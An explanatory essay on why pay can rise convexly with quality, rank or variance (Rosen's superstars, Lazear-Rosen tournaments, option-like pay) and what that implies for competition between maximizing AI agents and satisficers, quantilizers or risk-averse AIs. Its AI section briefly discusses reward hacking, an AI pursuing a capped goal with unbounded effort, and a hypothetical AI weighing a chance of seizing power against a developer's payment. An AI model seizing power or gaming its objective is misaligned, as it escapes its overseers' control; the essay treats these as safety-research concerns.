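# Quality, rank and variance as distinct sources of convex economic payoffs

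## Convex payoffs and agents of limited ambition

For some work, pay rises more than proportionally with quality. A result that is 10% better may earn 50% more, or it may earn everything while the slightly worse result earns nothing. Economists have studied the reasons mainly in the incomes of star performers, promotions inside firms and financial options. The same reasons matter for artificial intelligence, because how a task pays helps determine what kind of AI agent an employer would want to use for it.

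A recording is the simplest case. Listeners pay for how good it is, and another copy costs almost nothing to make, so a better recording can sell at a higher price and reach more listeners, up to the whole market. The economist Sherwin Rosen based a model of stars' incomes on this. The recording's earnings are a quality payoff, which depends on how good the result is, regardless of what rivals achieve.

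When a firm promotes the best of five candidates, the winner gets the same raise whether the win was narrow or wide, and the runner-up gets nothing. This is a rank payoff, which depends only on a result's place among competitors' results. Economists use the term "tournament" for a contest in which the organizer fixes the prizes in advance and awards them by rank.

A share option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a set price, say $50. If the share trades at $70, the option is worth $20. If it trades at $40, or at $5, the holder lets the option lapse. Pay that keeps gains above some level and cuts off losses below it is an option-like payoff. Actual pay often mixes rewards for quality and rank with option-like payoffs. A recording also competes for a place in the charts, and an executive who holds options may also be hoping for promotion.

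### Convexity and spread

A payoff rule converts a result, or a set of competitors' results, into money. The rule is convex when each additional unit of improvement earns more than the one before. On a graph, a straight line between any two points of a convex curve lies on or above the curve. Under a concave rule, each additional unit earns less, and the line lies on or below the curve. A linear rule, the boundary case between the two, pays the same for every unit.

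Results also vary from one attempt to the next. Their average and their spread, or how widely they scatter around that average, describe most of what matters about them. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the average.

Suppose pay in dollars equals the square of the result, as it would if price and number of buyers both rose in proportion to quality. One worker delivers a 5 every time and earns $25. Another is equally likely to deliver a 2 or an 8. The second worker's average result is also 5, but the pay is either $4 or $64, for an average of $34. The good result pays $39 more than the steady worker earns, while the bad one pays only $21 less. This is an instance of Jensen's inequality, which the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen proved in 1906. For any convex function f and uncertain result X, the average of f(X) is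 at least f of the average of X, or E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X]).

This follows because a convex pay curve never dips below a line that touches it at the average result. Average pay is therefore at least the average height of the line. Because the line is straight, its average height is its height at the average result, which equals the pay for that result. For concave pay, the inequality reverses. If pay were the square root of the result, the steady worker would earn $2.24 and the erratic one would average $2.12.

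So a convex payoff rewards spread unless the curve is straight over the whole range that the results cover, in which case spread has no effect.

Jensen's inequality compares an uncertain result with a certain one. The standard tool for comparing two uncertain results is the mean-preserving spread, which Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970) supplied in *Increasing Risk*. A mean-preserving spread moves some probability from the middle of a distribution to both tails while keeping the average the same. They proved that three descriptions of a distribution B as "riskier" than a distribution A are equivalent: B results from A by a series of such spreads; B equals A plus noise that averages zero whatever A's result; and no one with a concave valuation prefers B to A. Because the negative of a convex function is concave, the third description implies that every convex payoff rule pays at least as much,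 on average, after a mean-preserving spread as before it.

One step of Rothschild and Stiglitz's proof connects the general case with options. It applies the concavity condition to a kinked function, max(y − x, 0), which pays the amount by which a result x falls short of a level y. If the two distributions have equal averages and the expected payoff is at least as high under the riskier one for every y, then a series of mean-preserving spreads leads from the less risky distribution to the riskier one, to any desired accuracy. When the averages are equal, comparing expected shortfalls below y gives the same result as comparing expected excesses above y. A mean-preserving spread is therefore exactly a change that keeps the average the same and does not lower the value of any option on the result, whatever the exercise price.

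A larger standard deviation does not guarantee this. Suppose one worker delivers a 4 nine times in ten and a 14 once in ten, while another delivers a 1 or a 9 with equal chances. Both average 5, but the standard deviations are 3 and 4, so the second worker looks riskier. Under squared pay, the second worker earns more on average ($41 against $34). But under a rule that pays only the excess above 10, the second worker never earns anything, while the first earns 40 cents on average. Rothschild and Stiglitz showed that ranking by variance, the square of the standard deviation, is reliable for all distributions only when the payoff is quadratic. It is also reliable when distributions differ only in where they are centered and how far they are stretched, as bell curves do. In other cases, the shape of the tail can matter more than the standard deviation.

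All three sources can reward spread, but in different amounts and under different conditions. The table applies three payoff rules to one worker. The quality rule pays the square of the worker's result. The rank rule pays $50 if the worker beats a rival whose result is 7. The option-like rule pays any excess above 5.

| Payoff rule | 5 every time | 6 every time | 2 or 8, equal chances | 2 or 8, once the rival improves from 7 to 9 |
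|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | $25 | $36 | $34 | $34 |
| Rank | $0 | $0 | $25 | $0 |
| Option-like | $0 | $1 | $1.50 | $1.50 |

With these numbers, the quality rule pays more for raising the average by one unit than for all of the erratic worker's spread, while the option-like rule pays more for the spread. The option-like rule stops rewarding spread once all results are above the exercise level. A worker whose result is equally likely to be 8 or 10 then earns the same on average as one who always gets 9. The rank rule is the only one under which pay depends on the rival's result.

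Rank pay is not convex throughout. Against a rival whose result is known to be 7, pay is flat below 7, jumps there, and is flat again above it. Spread helps a worker who trails the rival, but if the rival's result were 4, the steady worker would win $50 every time and the erratic one only half the time. Uncertainty about the rivals smooths the jump into a curve. With four rivals whose results scatter evenly and independently between 0 and 10, the chance that a result x beats them all is (x/10)⁴, which is steeply convex. A result of 5 wins about 6% of the time and an 8 about 41%.

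### Agents that maximize and agents that stop

A maximizing agent always prefers the option that scores highest on its objective, however well it has already done. AI safety researchers have proposed several alternatives, grouped here as limited-ambition agents. Some are designed to stop at a target, some to choose among good options without insisting on the best, and some to value each further gain less than the last.

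A satisficer takes the first action that clears a set threshold, an idea that goes back to Herbert Simon in the 1950s. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed, ranks a pool of ordinary actions and picks at random from the top share, for example the best tenth. An aspiration-based agent receives its goal as a constraint, such as keeping expected output between 90 and 100 units, and uses other criteria such as safety to choose among the plans that satisfy it. An agent that is risk-averse in resources values each further dollar or unit of computing power less than the one before. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), for example, such an agent takes a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing.

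The main reason to want these designs is that people write objectives imperfectly, and hard optimization finds the flaws. *Mild optimization*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of an AI told to paint one car pink. The hope is that it paints the car and stops, instead of covering galaxies with pink cars. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the statistical point with a heap of apples that contains a rotten one. A random pick from a large heap is very likely safe, but a search for the extreme might select only from the bad ones. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a similar intuition about reward hacking, in which a system scores highly without doing what its designers meant. The intuition is that finding such a trick may take more optimization than finding the intended behavior.

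An agent with a limited goal can still go to extremes to achieve it. *Mild optimization* describes an AI whose score is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Although the score can't exceed 1, the AI still prefers a 0.9999 chance of success to a 0.999 chance, and could use any amount of energy to gain the difference. If the agent only has to reach a set probability of success, say 0.95, it may stop there. But it doesn't have to, because an extreme plan also meets the threshold, and so does building a maximizer to do the job. The limit therefore has to be on how the agent chooses, and has to apply to anything the agent builds.

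Risk aversion in resources serves a different purpose, which is to let developers buy off an AI with a small payment if its goals turn out wrong. Forethought recommends a valuation of the form u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the agent's wealth and α sets how fast further wealth loses its value. This function never reaches 1, but with α at 0.01 per dollar it already exceeds 0.9999 at $1,000, so the whole universe is worth hardly more to the agent than $1,000. Suppose such an agent gives itself a 50% chance of seizing power and gives its makers a 51% chance of honoring a promised payment. An offer of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. A risk-neutral agent with the same chance of success would demand more than half the universe's resources, even if it trusted the offer completely. Developers can afford to train only on gambles with low stakes, however, while safety depends on choices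 at astronomically high ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper, studies that gap using the small language model Qwen3-8B.

### The competitive worry

Employers want performance as well as safety. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* expects satisficers and quantilizers to carry "a significant performance cost" because they restrict planning and execution across the board, so it does not expect them to be a cost-effective safeguard. This forecast is not based on measurement, but it comes from a laboratory that would have to bear the loss in performance. The paper is more favorable to short planning horizons, which need not hurt performance within the horizon. A short horizon is a case of bounded scope, a limit on which actions and outcomes an agent considers. An agent that plans only one day ahead can still be a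 maximizer, because it can choose the best possible plan for that day.

How much a loss of performance matters depends on the contest. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, separates performance (how well a system does the task), cost (how cheaply it does so) and date (how soon it is available). He guessed that AI designed to avoid large effects on the world would do badly as an adviser in a struggle among great powers but remain competitive in a gradually automating economy. He also suggested, about safer designs in general, that the gains from sacrificing what humans value may be small, in which case firms that refuse to do so would lose out only under extremely intense competition.

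Convex pay turns small differences in results into large differences in income. Suppose a maximizing agent's result scores 10 and a limited-ambition agent's scores 9. Under linear pay, a firm that uses the limited-ambition agent earns 10% less than it would with the maximizer. If pay is proportional to the square of the score, it earns 19% less. If pay is proportional to the amount above 8, it earns half as much, and if only the better result is paid, it earns nothing. If pay for valuable work is mostly convex, firms that use limited-ambition agents may lose to firms that use maximizers, and the safer designs may disappear from the market even if they work well.

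O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, see the pressure as a property of the whole economy. They want AI to satisfice, meaning that it should meet several thresholds at once without pushing any single objective to the extreme, and they argue that competition, profit and speed lead developers away from this. They propose correspondingly large remedies: caps on resource use, not-for-profit ownership of the core AI laboratories, and an economy that no longer aims at growth. Whether such large changes are needed depends partly on how much of the pressure favors maximizers.

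There is some reason to doubt that convex payoffs always favor agents of unlimited ambition. Forethought argues that an agent can be risk-averse about its own resources and still take risks with its employer's, much as hedge funds write bonus contracts that bring cautious traders closer to risk-neutral with the fund's money. It adds that an agent can value additional dollars less without working less hard for them. The worry about competition also conflates the claim that pay rises steeply with better results and the claim that only an agent with no stopping point can deliver those results. A satisficer with a threshold of 10 will deliver a 10 if it can find one. If pay in dollars is the square of quality, a worker who tosses a coin to decide between producing a 2 and an 8 earns $34 on average without maximizing anything, while a worker who always produces a 5 earns $25.

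## Payoffs that rise with absolute quality

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), Sherwin Rosen tried to explain why a few performers earn far more than others who seem almost as good. His model assumes that buyers prefer one excellent performance to several mediocre ones, and that sellers can reach more buyers at little extra cost. In its simplest result, pay grows with the square of quality, as in several of the examples above.

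### Buyers and the price of quality

Lesser talent is a poor substitute for greater talent, which economists call imperfect substitution. For example, hearing several mediocre singers does not add up to a great concert, and most people would pay more than 10% extra for a surgeon who saves 10% more lives.

Rosen modeled this by assuming that every performance takes the buyer's time as well as money. Let z be the quality of a performance and n the number of performances a buyer attends. The buyer values the product nz, so two performances of quality 5 would be as good as one of quality 10 if attending took no time. If the time spent at each performance is worth s dollars, a performance priced at p(z) has a full cost of p(z) + s, and the buyer looks for the lowest full cost per unit of quality, (p(z) + s)/z. Schulze notes in *Superstars*, a handbook entry on the theory, that this is a convenient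 shortcut because it assumes the preference for quality instead of explaining it.

If all buyers value their time equally, every seller with customers must offer the same cost per unit of quality, v. A seller who charged more would lose everyone, and one who charged less would have a queue. Setting (p(z) + s)/z equal to v gives

p(z) = vz − s.

Suppose v is $2 and an evening is worth $10 to every buyer. A performance of quality 10 then sells for $10 and one of quality 20 for $30, three times as much for twice the quality. A performance of quality 5 sells for nothing, because the evening it takes up is worth as much as the show. The price rises more than proportionally with quality, but it is not convex, since each extra unit adds the same $2.

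### Sellers and the size of the market

The convexity comes from the sellers. A seller with talent q chooses how many buyers, m, to serve, at a total cost of C(m). In the simple case every buyer receives quality q however many others there are, so the seller's net revenue is

R = (vq − s)m − C(m).

The seller expands until the price, vq − s, equals the cost of serving one more buyer, C′(m). A more talented seller gets a higher price and so serves more buyers before reaching that point.

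A small gain in talent raises the price by v for each of the m buyers, so R′ = vm. (The seller also takes on a few more buyers, but they add almost nothing to net revenue, because the last buyer was only just worth serving.) The audience m itself grows with talent, at the rate v/C″, where C″ measures how fast the cost of an additional buyer rises. Each further unit of talent therefore applies to a larger audience than the one before, and

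R″ = v²/C″.

Earnings are convex in talent whenever each additional buyer costs more to serve than the last. The convexity is stronger when this cost rises more slowly.

In Rosen's example, serving m buyers costs the seller C(m) = m²/2, and buyers' time costs nothing. A seller of talent q serves vq buyers at a price of vq each, so revenue is v²q². Costs take half of that, leaving R = v²q²/2. If v is $1, a seller of talent 10 serves 10 buyers at $10 each and keeps $50, while a seller of talent 20 serves 20 buyers at $20 each and keeps $200. Doubling talent quadruples earnings because it doubles both the price and the audience.

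Rosen also considered crowding, where the quality each listener receives falls as the audience grows. A concert, for example, is better in a medium-sized hall than in a stadium. The effect on earnings depends on how much talent reduces the damage from crowding. Suppose that serving people costs nothing, that time is free, and that each of m listeners receives quality z = q − m/q from a performer of talent q, so an additional listener reduces quality less when the performer is better. The seller maximizes v(q − m/q)m by choosing m = q²/2, which gives each listener quality q/2 and the seller vq³/4. A performer with twice the talent then earns eight times as much, from four times the audience at twice the price. If the damage falls faster with talent, as in z = q − m/q², the best audience size grows with the cube of talent, and a performer with twice the talent earns sixteen times as much.

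Crowding can also remove the convexity. If each additional listener lowers the quality of every performer's show by the same percentage, as in z = q(1 − m) with m measured in suitable units, all performers choose the same audience size, and one with twice the talent earns only twice as much. Convex pay therefore depends on better sellers being able to serve more people without spoiling what they sell.

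### What each ingredient contributes

The table uses the numbers above to separate the effects of imperfect substitution and cheap duplication. It keeps v at $2 and compares a seller of quality 20 with one of quality 10. Either both sellers have the same size audience, as in a small theater, or each chooses its audience size at a cost of m²/2.

| | Same audience for both | Each seller chooses an audience |
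|---|---|---|
| Buyers' time is free | 2 times the earnings | 4 times |
| A performance takes $10 of time | 3 times | 9 times |

A seller with quality 11 earns 10% more than one with quality 10 if both serve the same audience, and 21% more if each chooses its audience size. Imperfect substitution raises these advantages to 20% and 44%, but with a fixed audience the payoff still rises linearly with quality. Schulze argues that buyers' willingness to pay makes income convex even before scale is considered. With identical buyers, willingness to pay does make income rise more than proportionally with quality, but each additional unit of quality adds more income than the last only because better sellers serve more people.

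The arrival of local television in the United States, studied by Koenig (2021) in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, provides good evidence that scale has this effect on pay. Successful entertainers had played to a few hundred people at a time, and television gave them audiences at least ten times larger. Early stations had to film close to their antennas, so a new station enlarged the market only for entertainers in its area. After a launch, the share of local entertainers with incomes in the top 1% of the national wage distribution doubled. Mid-paid jobs became scarcer, and the total number of entertainers fell by about 13%.

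Two historical accidents make it unlikely that stations simply opened where entertainers were already doing well. In 1948 the regulator froze all licensing after finding an error in its model of signal interference, and the places that lost their expected stations as a result showed no such change. The local effect also disappeared once the videotape recorder, introduced in 1956, had moved filming to the national level.

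The effect is smaller than the simple formulas suggest. In estimates from the study that Autor (2026) reproduces in the MIT lecture *Superstars and Mediocrities*, doubling the potential audience raised pay near the top of the profession by only 11% or 12%. Much of the gain from a larger market must have gone to people other than the performers or been lost to competition among them.

### When one seller serves the whole market

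As C″ approaches zero, v²/C″ grows without limit. If each additional copy costs no more than the last and crowding does no harm, the best seller can serve everyone, as is nearly the case with recordings. Only potential competition from the next-best seller then limits the price.

Suppose that copies are free to make, and call the qualities of the best and next-best sellers q₁ and q₂. The next-best seller can go as low as a price of zero, at which a buyer gives up only time and pays s/q₂ per unit of quality. To keep the market, the best seller has to match that, so v = s/q₂. The highest price that does so is vq₁ − s. Since s equals vq₂, this is v(q₁ − q₂). With M buyers, the winner's rent, or income beyond what it takes to keep the winner in business, is

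M × v × (q₁ − q₂),

which is the size of the market, times the price per unit of quality, times the gap to the next-best seller.

If 10 million people each give up $10 of time to hear an album, and the two best albums have qualities of 101 and 100, then v is 10 cents. The better album sells for 10 cents and earns $1 million, while the other earns nothing. If buyers' time had no value, the better album would also earn nothing, because listeners could make up for the missing quality by hearing a few more free albums. A larger market therefore multiplies the rent, but when copies are free, there is a rent only if lesser quality is a poor substitute for greater quality.

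Although buyers in this model care only about absolute quality, the winner's income depends on relative quality. If the better album improves from 101 to 102, its rent doubles. If both albums improve by 10 units, the rent falls slightly, to about $909,000, because the gap is still one unit and each unit of quality is now cheaper. Listeners get the whole benefit of an improvement that every seller can make.

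This is still not a rank payoff, because the album earns twice as much when it wins by two units of quality as when it wins by one. For a given best rival, the album earns nothing until its quality exceeds the rival's, and from there its payoff rises linearly with the margin. A call option has the same payoff shape, with the strike price in place of the rival's quality.

Cheap copying can leave the seller of the best work no richer, as the economists Lex Borghans and Loek Groot showed in 1998. In a two-person version of their example, two buyers value one artist's work at $1 and another's at $2, and each artist can serve one buyer. The better artist earns $2 and the lesser artist earns $1. When copying becomes free, the lesser artist can offer to serve both buyers for almost nothing, so the better artist can charge only the $1 difference. The better artist still earns $2, now from two sales,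 while the lesser artist earns nothing. This result depends on having as many artists as buyers. With a hundred buyers and the same two artists, the better artist would earn $2 before free copying and $100 after it.

In less extreme markets, pay depends on many such gaps. Autor's lecture presents assignment models, which economists use mainly to study executive pay. In these models, employers of different sizes compete for workers of different talent, and the largest employer hires the best worker. Pay rises from each worker to the next in the ranking by the difference in their talent times the size of the job. Each worker's pay therefore depends on the people ranked below, not those above. The person just above a jump in talent collects its whole value.

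Autor also points out that the units of talent are arbitrary in these models. Anyone can stretch the top of the scale and adjust the formula for output to match without changing any wage. A claim that pay is convex in talent therefore has no meaning until something fixes the scale. In Rosen's model the buyers fix it, because a performance of quality 10 is one they would value as much as two performances of quality 5, leaving aside the time they take. Such a scale is hard to find outside the model, so Koenig studied how the spread of incomes changed instead of comparing incomes with talent.

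*The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets* (2026) applies Rosen's reasoning to software and other digital goods, where one product can serve very many users. It argues that when users' attention is scarce, easier entry may concentrate demand on fewer products. This may not raise the winner's profit, because the winner's rent depends on the gap between the best product and the next, and more entrants may narrow that gap.

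### Can prices flatten at the top?

Rosen went on to drop the assumption that all buyers value their time equally. People whose time is worth more mind a high ticket price less, so they go to the best performers, and Rosen concluded that the price of quality could then only become convex. Champarnaud (2011), in *Prices for superstars can flatten out*, argues that it can equally well become concave. In this account, connoisseurs need less time for each work because they already know how to judge it. If connoisseurs are few and go to the best artists, prices flatten at the top, while the many less expert buyers bid up prices in the middle. Picasso, Dalí and Miró, for example, sold many engravings to connoisseurs at prices that were low for artists of their reputation. In one set of Champarnaud's simulations, making top talent scarcer turned a convex price curve into a concave one.

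Champarnaud's conclusion is broader than the proof supports. The proof tests whether a buyer has chosen the best quality while holding fixed the number of works the buyer takes. In Rosen's model buyers choose both, so under a concave price curve each buyer chooses either the lowest or the highest quality. Suppose performances of quality 1, 2 and 3 cost $2, $6 and $8. A buyer who places no value on time pays $2, $3 or $2.67 per unit of quality and chooses quality 1. A buyer who values the time spent on each performance at $2 faces a total cost of $4, $4 or $3.33 per unit and chooses quality 3. No value of time makes quality 2 the best buy, so its seller would have to cut the price, and the curve would no longer be concave.

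Champarnaud's conclusion does hold where each buyer needs exactly one unit, as in Champarnaud's own example of choosing a single quality of divorce lawyer. Two cheap lawyers can't replace one good one at any price, so the price curve doesn't have to bend upward. Earnings can still be convex. If the price rises with talent to the power 0.75, which is concave, and sellers choose a market size m at a cost of m²/2, earnings rise with talent to the power 1.5. A better seller's larger market makes up for the flattening of prices unless they flatten considerably.

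### Convex earnings without superstar conditions

In *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars*, Perri (2012) drops the strong form of both of Rosen's assumptions. In the model, lesser quality is a perfect substitute for greater quality, so a performer who is five times as good commands exactly five times the price. Each additional sale costs more than the last, so no one can take over the market. The market has many ordinary sellers, who enter and leave freely and make no profit, and a few stars, whose number depends on consumers' tastes.

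In one of Perri's numerical examples, 75 ordinary sellers have quality 1 and five stars have quality 5. An ordinary seller sells half a unit at $1, and a star sells 2.5 units at $5. A star therefore takes in $12.50 and an ordinary seller 50 cents, so five times the quality brings 25 times the revenue. The stars are about 6% of the sellers and collect 62.5% of the revenue. Revenue from American concerts was similarly concentrated in 1982, when the top 5% of artists took 62% of ticket revenue (their share reached 84% in 2003). Perri chose the numbers for simplicity, so the match shows only that a competitive market could produce such concentration.

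The 25-fold difference is Rosen's square rule again, with no value placed on buyers' time. Where two mediocre people can achieve as much as one very good one, the price of a single performance is only proportional to quality. Earnings are still convex, even without imperfect substitution, because the better performer also finds it worthwhile to sell more performances. Koenig told the American Economic Association that superstar effects do not arise in such markets, which is right about the price of a performance but not about earnings.

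In Perri's market, small differences in quality lead to only small differences in earnings. A performer who is 1% better earns about 2% more but does not take the whole market. Stars are rich because they are much better than most performers, and a performer who is slightly worse than a star earns almost as much.

In Perri's model, revenue is no longer convex in quality if costs also rise fast enough with quality. If the cost of producing a given amount rises with quality to the power σ, and cost still rises with the square of output, then revenue rises with quality to the power 2 − σ. When quality does not affect costs (σ = 0), revenue rises with the square of quality. When costs rise in proportion to quality (σ = 1), revenue does too, and when costs rise faster than that, revenue is concave. A performer whose better shows need ever more rehearsal and equipment each night would therefore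 not earn a star's income, even with Rosen's audience.

### Stars who are no better than the rest

Moshe Adler raises a more fundamental objection, denying that the market pays for quality. Adler (2005), in *Stardom and Talent*, starts with a problem in Rosen's account of recordings. If several artists share the top level of talent, one of them still serves the whole market, since a recording costs the same to produce however many copies sell. But the others can replace that artist at any moment, so the price falls to the average cost and the star is poor. In the formula for the winner's rent, the gap is zero. If one artist is much better than everyone else, the most profitable choice may be a high price and a small audience. Rosen's star is therefore both very rich and very popular only if the lead in talent is neither too small nor too large.

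Adler argues that people enjoy art more the more they know about it, and that they learn by talking with others and by reading about artists. Both are easier when the artist is popular, so listeners prefer artists whom others have already chosen. Among many equally gifted singers, one gets slightly more listeners by chance, and that small lead attracts others and keeps growing. An equally talented rival can't draw those listeners away even with a lower price, because a discount doesn't give them more people to talk with about the rival's music. People know the star's work better and therefore enjoy it more, which makes the star's success look like proof of talent.

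The evidence does not settle which account is right. Hamlen (1991), in *Superstardom in Popular Music*, compared singers' record sales with a technical measure of the richness of their voices. Singers with better voices sold more records, but sales rose less than proportionally with voice quality, which is the opposite of magnification. Schulze objects that a rich voice is only a small part of what fans of Bob Dylan or AC/DC pay for. Another study found that gold records are distributed among performers as if all performers were equally talented and each buyer tended to copy earlier buyers. Schulze replies that buyers who seek out quality but have somewhat different tastes could produce the same pattern.

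A piano competition gives Adler better support. At the Queen Elizabeth competition in Brussels, the pianists play in an order drawn by lot, and the economists Victor Ginsburgh and Jan van Ours found that this order affects who wins. Pianists who do well there go on to have more successful careers. Some of that success must come from the luck of the draw, though the finding doesn't show how much.

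If Adler is right about a market, an employer gains little by raising quality beyond the level that many rivals already reach, and does better by getting an early lead in popularity. But this applies only where buyers benefit from choosing what others choose. Adler excludes plumbers, for instance, because customers don't need to discuss a plumber with friends to benefit from a repair, so a plumber who is as good as the most popular one gets just as much work.

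## Payoffs that depend on rank

*Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) shows that a tournament with prizes of the right size draws exactly as much effort from workers as paying each of them for output.

### Two workers and two prizes

In their model, each of two workers chooses a level of investment μ, such as training, and then produces

q = μ + ε,

where ε is luck. Luck averages zero, and one worker's luck is independent of the other's. Investment costs C(μ), and each additional unit costs more than the last. The employer sees output but can't tell how much of it came from luck. Whoever produces more receives W₁ and the other receives W₂, whatever the margin.

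Worker j beats worker k if j's lead in investment is larger than k's advantage in luck, ε_k − ε_j. Let G(x) be the probability that this difference in luck is below x, and let g be its density. Worker j then wins with probability G(μ_j − μ_k) and can expect a net income of

W₂ + (W₁ − W₂)G(μ_j − μ_k) − C(μ_j).

An extra unit of investment raises the expected prize at the rate (W₁ − W₂)g(μ_j − μ_k) and costs C′(μ_j). The worker invests up to the point where these are equal. Because the two workers are alike, they end up choosing the same μ, so

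C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂)g(0).

The term g(0) measures how likely a near tie is, and so how often a little more output would change the winner. The prizes affect effort only through the gap between them. Adding $1,000 to both prizes makes the contest more attractive to enter but gives no one in it a reason to work harder. *How noise affects effort in tournaments* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2020) shows that the same holds with any number of contestants. *Testing the Theory of Tournaments* (Knoeber and Thurman, 1994) checked the prediction on American farmers who raise chickens under contract and are paid according to their relative performance. Changes in the level of prizes that left the gaps the same did not affect the farmers' performance.

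Employers still have to choose the gap. Suppose each unit of output sells for V. Competition for workers drives profits to zero, so the two prizes must average Vμ, and a worker's average income after investment costs is Vμ − C(μ). The employers who attract workers are those whose prizes make this as large as possible, which happens when C′(μ) = V. The gap that brings this about is

W₁ − W₂ = V/g(0).

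For example, let V be $1, let investment cost μ²/2 dollars, and let luck follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The next unit of investment costs μ dollars, which equals V at the best level, 1. The difference between two workers' luck has a standard deviation of about 0.71 and a density at zero of 0.564. The gap between the prizes is V divided by that density, or $1.77. Since the prizes average $1, the winner gets $1.89 and the loser $0.11. Each worker wins half the time and keeps $0.50 on average after spending $0.50 on investment. A worker who invested nothing would save that $0.50 but win only 8% of the time, for an average of $0.25.

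### Why a contest needs luck

If the standard deviation of luck is only 0.2, near ties are more likely when both workers invest the same amount, and the formula gives a smaller gap of $0.71. The prizes are then $1.35 and $0.65. If both workers invest 1, each still keeps $0.50 on average. But a worker who invests nothing is almost sure to lose and collect $0.65, with no costs to subtract. A worker therefore gains by cutting investment from 1 to 0, though not by changing it slightly. Once one worker invests nothing, the other no longer needs to invest 1 either, and at these prizes no pair of fixed investments is stable.

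Lazear and Rosen noted the problem in a footnote: "Contests are feasible only when chance is a significant factor." With the costs assumed here, the standard deviation must be at least about 0.29 for both workers to invest 1. More generally, Drugov and Ryvkin (2018) show in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* that a stable outcome is guaranteed if luck is dispersed enough, costs rise steeply enough and there are not too many contestants.

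An employer who measures output too precisely could narrow the gap between the prizes, but in the example the workers would then invest no more than about 0.7. The employer might do better to rank them less accurately. In *The Limits of Meritocracy*, Morgan, Tumlinson and Várdy (2018) study a contest with a fixed prize, in a version of the model where luck multiplies output instead of adding to it. When contestants are alike and each unit of output costs more than the last, total output is highest at the smallest amount of noise that still allows stable choices. With less noise, contestants vary their effort unpredictably, which is wasteful because raising effort adds more to costs than lowering it by the same amount saves. If two workers with the costs above compete for a single prize of $1, each produces 1 at the best noise level, but an average of only 0.94 under perfectly accurate ranking.

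More luck than a contest needs weakens the incentive from any given prizes, but variance is not always the right measure of luck. Drugov and Ryvkin compare two distributions on the range from −1 to 1, one concentrated near the middle and the other near the ends. The second has three times the variance, yet contestants in a two-person contest exert the same effort under both. Their effort depends on how often their luck nearly coincides, which is equally often under the two distributions.

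### Three schemes, one level of investment

A piece rate, which pays a fixed amount per unit of output, leads to the same investment as the tournament. If the worker in the example gets $1 per unit, the worker gains by investing until the next unit costs $1, which happens at an investment of 1.

A prize for passing a fixed standard does the same. Suppose the employer pays one amount for an output of at least 1 and a lower amount otherwise. The only luck that affects the outcome is now the worker's own, so a smaller gap of $1.25 between the two amounts is enough.

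| Scheme | Pay | Investment | Average pay | Standard deviation of pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | $1 per unit | 1 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Fixed standard | $1.63 for an output of at least 1, otherwise $0.37 | 1 | $1 | $0.63 |
| Tournament | $1.89 for the higher output, $0.11 for the lower | 1 | $1 | $0.89 |

The schemes differ only in how risky the pay is, so risk-neutral workers have no reason to prefer one to another. Employers get the same output for the same average pay.

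A standard gives the strongest incentive when it is set where results are most common, because a small improvement is then most likely to turn a fail into a pass. In the example, lowering the standard from 1 to 0.5 without changing the prizes would make an additional unit of investment worth 39% less to a worker who invests 1. *Tournaments with a Standard* (Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang, 2024) extends this to contests in which a contestant must both pass a standard and rank highly. The Netflix Prize, for example, went to the best algorithm for predicting film ratings, provided that it was at least 10% more accurate than Netflix's own. In these contests, the standard that draws the most effort is at a peak in the distribution of performance, whatever the prizes. Such a contest may have no winner, as in the 2004 DARPA Grand Challenge, a 142-mile race for driverless cars in which the best car covered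 only 7.32 miles.

### What a large prize does not show

A vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president. Lazear and Rosen point out that the person's skills can hardly have tripled that day. They explain the raise as a prize, meant to make everyone who hopes to win it work harder in the years before. The president may be no more productive than a vice-president's salary would suggest.

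The gap depends on luck as well as on the value of the work. If the standard deviation of luck in the example doubles to 1, the gap doubles to $3.54. The winner then gets $2.77, and the loser has to pay $0.77. Both workers still invest 1, and each still produces output worth $1 on average. An observer who judged the value of work by pay would wrongly conclude that good work had become far more valuable, when only the variation in luck had increased.

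The employer may learn something about a worker from a win if luck includes lasting ability that no one could see beforehand. If luck has a standard deviation of 0.5, the winner's expected output is 1.28 and the loser's is 0.72. But this difference is worth $0.56, less than a third of the $1.77 pay gap.

Promotions through several levels add a further reason for a large top prize. Someone who wins an early round gets a chance at all the later prizes, but the winner of the final has nothing more to compete for. Rosen (1986), in *Prizes and Incentives in Elimination Tournaments*, concludes that the top prize must be especially large to keep the finalists working. Under the assumptions above, to draw an investment of 1 in every round of a knockout contest, each prize has to be $1.39 more than the one below it, except for the top prize, which has to be $1.77 more, even though the final is no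 more productive than the earlier rounds.

All this assumes that firms fix the prizes in advance. Waldman (2013), in *Classic promotion tournaments versus market-based tournaments*, asks whether that is the best way to model promotions. If other employers take a promotion as a sign of ability and bid for the person promoted, the raise reflects what they think that person is worth, so the pay gap is partly a measure of value.

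### How much quality rank pay calls for

In the example, the winner earns 17 times as much as the loser. Yet the workers invest no more than they would under a piece rate, because average pay rises much less steeply with investment than one might expect from the gap between the prizes. If both workers invest 1, each receives $1 on average. If one then invests slightly more while the other stays at 1, that worker's average pay rises at a rate of $1 per unit, just as under the piece rate.

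A worker who invests 2 against the same rival wins 92% of the time and receives $1.75 on average, less than the $2 that the piece rate would pay. At a lead of two units, further investment pays only 2 cents per unit. Someone who is far behind gains equally little from a small improvement. Average pay is therefore convex in investment below the rival's level and concave above it. With more rivals, the convex part extends further up because a worker has to beat the luckiest of them, but the curve still flattens once winning is nearly certain. In Rosen's model of stars, by contrast, each unit of talent adds more income than the last, however far ahead the star already is.

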